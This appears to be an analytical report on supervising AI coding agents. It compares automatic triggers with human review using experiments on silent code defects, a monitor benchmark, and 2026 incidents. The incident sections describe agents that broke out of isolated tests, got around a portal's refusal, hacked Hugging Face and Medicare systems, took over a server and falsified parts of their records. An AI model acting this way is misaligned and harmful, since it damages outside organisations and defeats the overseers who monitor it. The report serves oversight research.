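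The studies of approval and review can't show whether using agents erodes people's skills, because they last an hour or so and skills fade over months or years. One participant told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that they could "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems, but that describes a lack of effort, which a person can reverse the same day. The rise in interruptions among experienced users could mean that practice makes people better at supervising agents. To find out, researchers would have to test how well the same developers find faults without an agent's help, before and after a long period of using agents.

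## AI agents: failures outside the triggers

A coding agent can do harm without running a dangerous command. For example, it may write a billing program that handles ordinary charges correctly but ignores refunds. Claude Code's classifier would block nothing, and no error message would appear. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular AI users, who commonly checked only whether the visible result worked. Such users already practise condition-triggered supervision, with visible failure as the trigger.

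### Code that passes its checks

To measure what people miss when nothing visibly fails, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks each, with code written by a coding agent. The code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks in two, and failed the checks in the other two, where a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

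Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 per cent. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants couldn't submit a task until the checks passed, so visible failures were hard to overlook. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants repaired them. They also report no confidence ratings for the correct code or the visibly failing code, so it isn't clear whether participants felt more confident when the agent was right.

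A reviewer called only when a check failed would not have been called for any of the 71 silent defects. Reviewing everything as well as these participants did would still miss about three in five. It also takes a lot of time when most of the work is sound. If one piece of work in 20 has a silent defect and each review takes six minutes, a reviewer who catches 39 per cent of the defects spends about five hours for each one caught.

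In this experiment, a rule that sent work for a second review only when the first reviewer's confidence was 3 or lower would have flagged only 9 of the 43 misses. A company might adopt such a rule in the hope of saving time.

Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent in general terms to check its work. In 40 tasks they tested something that the requirements made risky, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants did not recognise this evidence in five cases. With the refunds, a charge followed by an equal refund should have given a total of zero, but participants had to think of testing that.

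Success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, and from 17 per cent among beginners to 57 per cent among advanced programmers. It also rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, after participants had seen their first results. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Developers at work seldom get such prompt feedback on what they missed, so their rate may be closer to 28 per cent.

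A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 defects involved only six people, and the overall repair rate for silent defects was almost the same before and after a visible failure, so this needs a larger experiment.

### Decisions the agent does not mention

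An agent can fail by making a choice that the user would have wanted to make. When tidying up after a session, for example, it might use only routine commands but delete saved data that the user meant to keep. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model can read an agent's work and pick out such decisions for a person to check, in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. A monitor that did this reliably would let condition-triggered supervision cover questionable judgements as well as dangerous commands.

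The AgentMonBench test has three parts with 100 examples each. Eight models took it, and two other AI models graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Part | How the researchers made the examples | What the monitor has to find | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Deleted 484 requirements from the documents for 100 programs | Important behaviour that the documents no longer mention | 0.56 (Kimi K3) |
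| SilentSwap | Changed the behaviour of each program in five ways that its existing tests did not detect | How the behaviour differs from the documents | 0.73 (Kimi K3) |
| FeedbackTrace | Cut off 100 real coding sessions just before the user objected to something | The decision that led to the objection | 0.52 (GLM-5.3) |

The best scores all came from monitors that were given organised material. For a coding session, software first grouped each request with the actions and replies that followed it. When the material was not organised, the best scores were 0.49, 0.69 and 0.51.

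FeedbackTrace is the most realistic part, since the objections came from real users, and its best score is the lowest of any part. Even that score is uncertain, because one grader gave GLM-5.3 0.57 and the other about 0.47. Three monitors working from the original record cited at least one correct piece of evidence 67 per cent of the time on average in the shortest third of sessions, but only 42 per cent in the longest third. People are also least likely to read long sessions in full.

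Every example in the main test contained something to find, and the instructions for SilentSwap even gave the number of changes. A monitor at work has no such assurance. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which half of the examples contained nothing worth reporting. These are the results for 50 real sessions of each kind, with the material organised:

| Monitor | Alerts when a decision needed the user | Alerts when none did |
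|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly every session, so it caught nearly all the decisions that needed the user. GLM-5.3 was best at distinguishing sessions that contained such a decision from those that didn't. Even so, if one session in 20 contained one, only about 15 per cent of GLM-5.3's alerts would be correct, and it would miss almost half of the decisions.

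Monitors did better on SilentSwap, where Kimi K3 flagged 88 per cent of the altered programs and 22 per cent of the unaltered ones. But each altered program had five changes, and detecting one was enough. A monitor with an independent 35 per cent chance of detecting each change would also flag 88 per cent of the altered programs. That 35 per cent chance is close to the 39 per cent of single silent defects that people fixed, although the programs and defects were different.

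Sun and colleagues also connected their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks based on documented problems. In one, data reserved for testing a model had leaked into its training and inflated its score. Codex disclosed all five problems with the monitor and none without it. The researchers chose the cases and ran each version once, so the results show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

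### Agents that entered real systems

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had entered computer systems without permission. The largest case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that should have had no connection to the internet. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored.

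The other cases are smaller, or less is public about them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions that Anthropic and Meta also reported their models hacking real systems during testing. Anthropic's disclosure concerned three organisations. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test, according to a short item in bzh.life's Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

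| Systems entered | Whose agents | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | What raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three outside organisations | Anthropic | From April | Disclosed on 30 July | Not stated |
| Three companies | Google | May | Disclosed in September | Not stated |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | 18 June | By 12 August | A later review |
| A software server inside OpenAI | OpenAI | 26 June to 4 July | Alert on 27 June, takeover recognised on 5 July | Monitoring alerts |
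| Hugging Face | OpenAI | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, then an alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| OpenAI's research network | OpenAI | 19 July | 19 July | A monitoring alert |

Triggers caught the two intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, an outsider caught the attack on Hugging Face, and a later review caught the Medicare case. Axios and bzh.life do not explain how Anthropic and Google found their incidents.

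An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when Australia's Medicare portal denied it some information, and it found a way around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that OpenAI found no evidence it had accessed patient records. Nobody in Australia noticed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

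OpenAI found the intrusion during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. It had logged the case by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after the event, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the more conspicuous Hugging Face attack had not prompted the review, the intrusion might still be unknown. A trigger on repeated refusals, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, might have detected it the day it happened.

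The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to a timeline by the blogger Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

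According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had little suspicion that its own agents were involved when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. It asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that some of these matched credentials it had already replaced after the attack.

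### Alerts that people answered

OpenAI's triggers had also gone off before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test and saw that they were leaving one another messages on a server, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Another team had noticed similar messages about a month earlier. On 5 July, after the server had failed, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route.

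On 27 June the trigger worked and people responded, but they misjudged what they saw, perhaps because signs of hacking are normal in a hacking test. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the messages between agents were, which a more sensitive threshold would not have corrected.

The company now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is a sensible default for a novel failure, because responders can stop it without first recognising it. It helps less when they are sure they have a harmless explanation.

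OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which covers the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, and recognising a known attack in old records is much easier than recognising the next one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the claim. METR did not verify OpenAI's account of the alerts or its response, which were outside the scope of the investigation.

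METR found that agents had falsified parts of what the record showed them doing in roughly 7 per cent of the agent records it evaluated. The changes it saw were small, but a falsified record could mislead any monitor of this kind in the same way that the Royal Majesty's position alarm was misled.

### Why the known cases mislead

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Such a list includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it overrepresents failures that set off alarms or disturb outsiders.

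Suppose 100 incidents happen on the same day. Triggers catch 20 of them immediately, and each of the other 80 has a 2 per cent chance of coming to light in any week. After 16 weeks, people have found about 22 of the 80. The public record then contains 42 incidents, and triggers appear to have caught nearly half of all incidents, although they caught only a fifth of the 100.

The same effect shortens the apparent delays. The average includes the eight-week delay in the Medicare case only because the search succeeded, and it omits any intrusion from the same month that nobody has found. OpenAI's prominence in the table is also a poor guide to how its agents compare with others, because OpenAI searched its records and published a detailed account, while a company that never searched would have no incidents to report.

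For these reasons, the share of cases in the table that triggers caught is not a detection rate. The table is better evidence that certain things can happen, such as people answering an alert and dismissing it.

### How common novel failures would have to be

Anthropic's August study supplies two detection rates for the break-even formula: 89 per cent for the classifier (h) and 13.6 per cent for the testers (w). Suppose the classifier catches no novel failures, so that g is 0, and people catch novel failures exactly as often as known ones, so that v equals w. The formula then becomes:

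u* = (h − w) / h = (0.89 − 0.136) / 0.89 ≈ 0.85

The trigger would find more failures than people would, unless more than about 85 per cent of the failures were novel. If half of 1,000 failures were novel, the trigger would catch 445 and people would catch 136. This is a strong result for the trigger because the first assumption is the worst possible one for it.

The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. The testers rejected only 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, which suggests that failures a trigger misses may be hard for people to catch too. The silent-defect experiment suggests otherwise, since participants fixed 39 per cent of the defects that the automatic checks could not detect. But they examined finished code for several minutes, whereas people usually spend a few seconds on an approval prompt. Working developers may also be more careful than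 the testers were.

| Case | People catch of known failures | People catch of novel failures | Trigger catches of novel failures | Novel share at which people catch as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 13.6% | 13.6% | 0% | 85% |
| Novel failures are as hard as the commands the classifier missed | 13.6% | 5% | 0% | 94% |
| People catch novel failures as often as silent defects | 13.6% | 39% | 0% | 66% |
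| The same, with a trigger that catches a few novel failures | 13.6% | 39% | 10% | 72% |
| Developers are three times as careful as the testers | 41% | 41% | 0% | 54% |

In every row, people would catch more only if most failures were novel. The rows combine figures from different tasks, so they indicate a range rather than a forecast. They are also based on the 89 per cent figure, which ambiguous instructions would probably lower.

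It is harder to say how well a trigger detects novel failures. Auto mode stopped 19 per cent of unauthorised actions in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks. If g were 19 per cent and v were 13.6, the trigger would do better however common novel failures were. But the classifier did no better than chance in those tasks, and a trigger that interrupts at random will also stop some failures because it stops many actions of every kind.

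Long incidents are better evidence that g is above zero. OpenAI had not expected its isolated agents to organise themselves, but their activity caused unusual traffic and eventually brought down a server, and both set off alerts. The August study tested one command at a time, whereas an attack of thousands of actions has many more chances to produce a side effect that sets off a trigger. The much smaller Medicare intrusion set off no alerts.

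### Counting harm instead of failures

A count of failures treats a deleted line of development and an attack on another company as equal. With the harm formula, the trigger and the watcher allow equal harm when an average novel failure is this many times as harmful as an average known one:

| Share of failures that are novel | If people catch 13.6% of novel failures | If people catch 39% of novel failures |
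|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 times | 17 times |
| 30% | 13 times | 4.5 times |
| 50% | 5.5 times | 1.9 times |

Such ratios are large but not absurd for AI agents. A developer can often restore a deleted branch in minutes. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, and OpenAI says its response involved the whole company. No one's triggers detected the Medicare intrusion either, yet Australia's deputy prime minister called its impact relatively minor. The average therefore depends heavily on a few large incidents, and too few cases have been disclosed to establish how often those occur.

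The calculation also depends on someone being available to watch. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its tests. If 20,000 ran at once and one person could follow 20 of them, watching them all would take 1,000 people on every shift. A developer with one agent can read everything it does, but a company running agents on that scale has no practical way to replace its triggers with people, though it can add random reviews.
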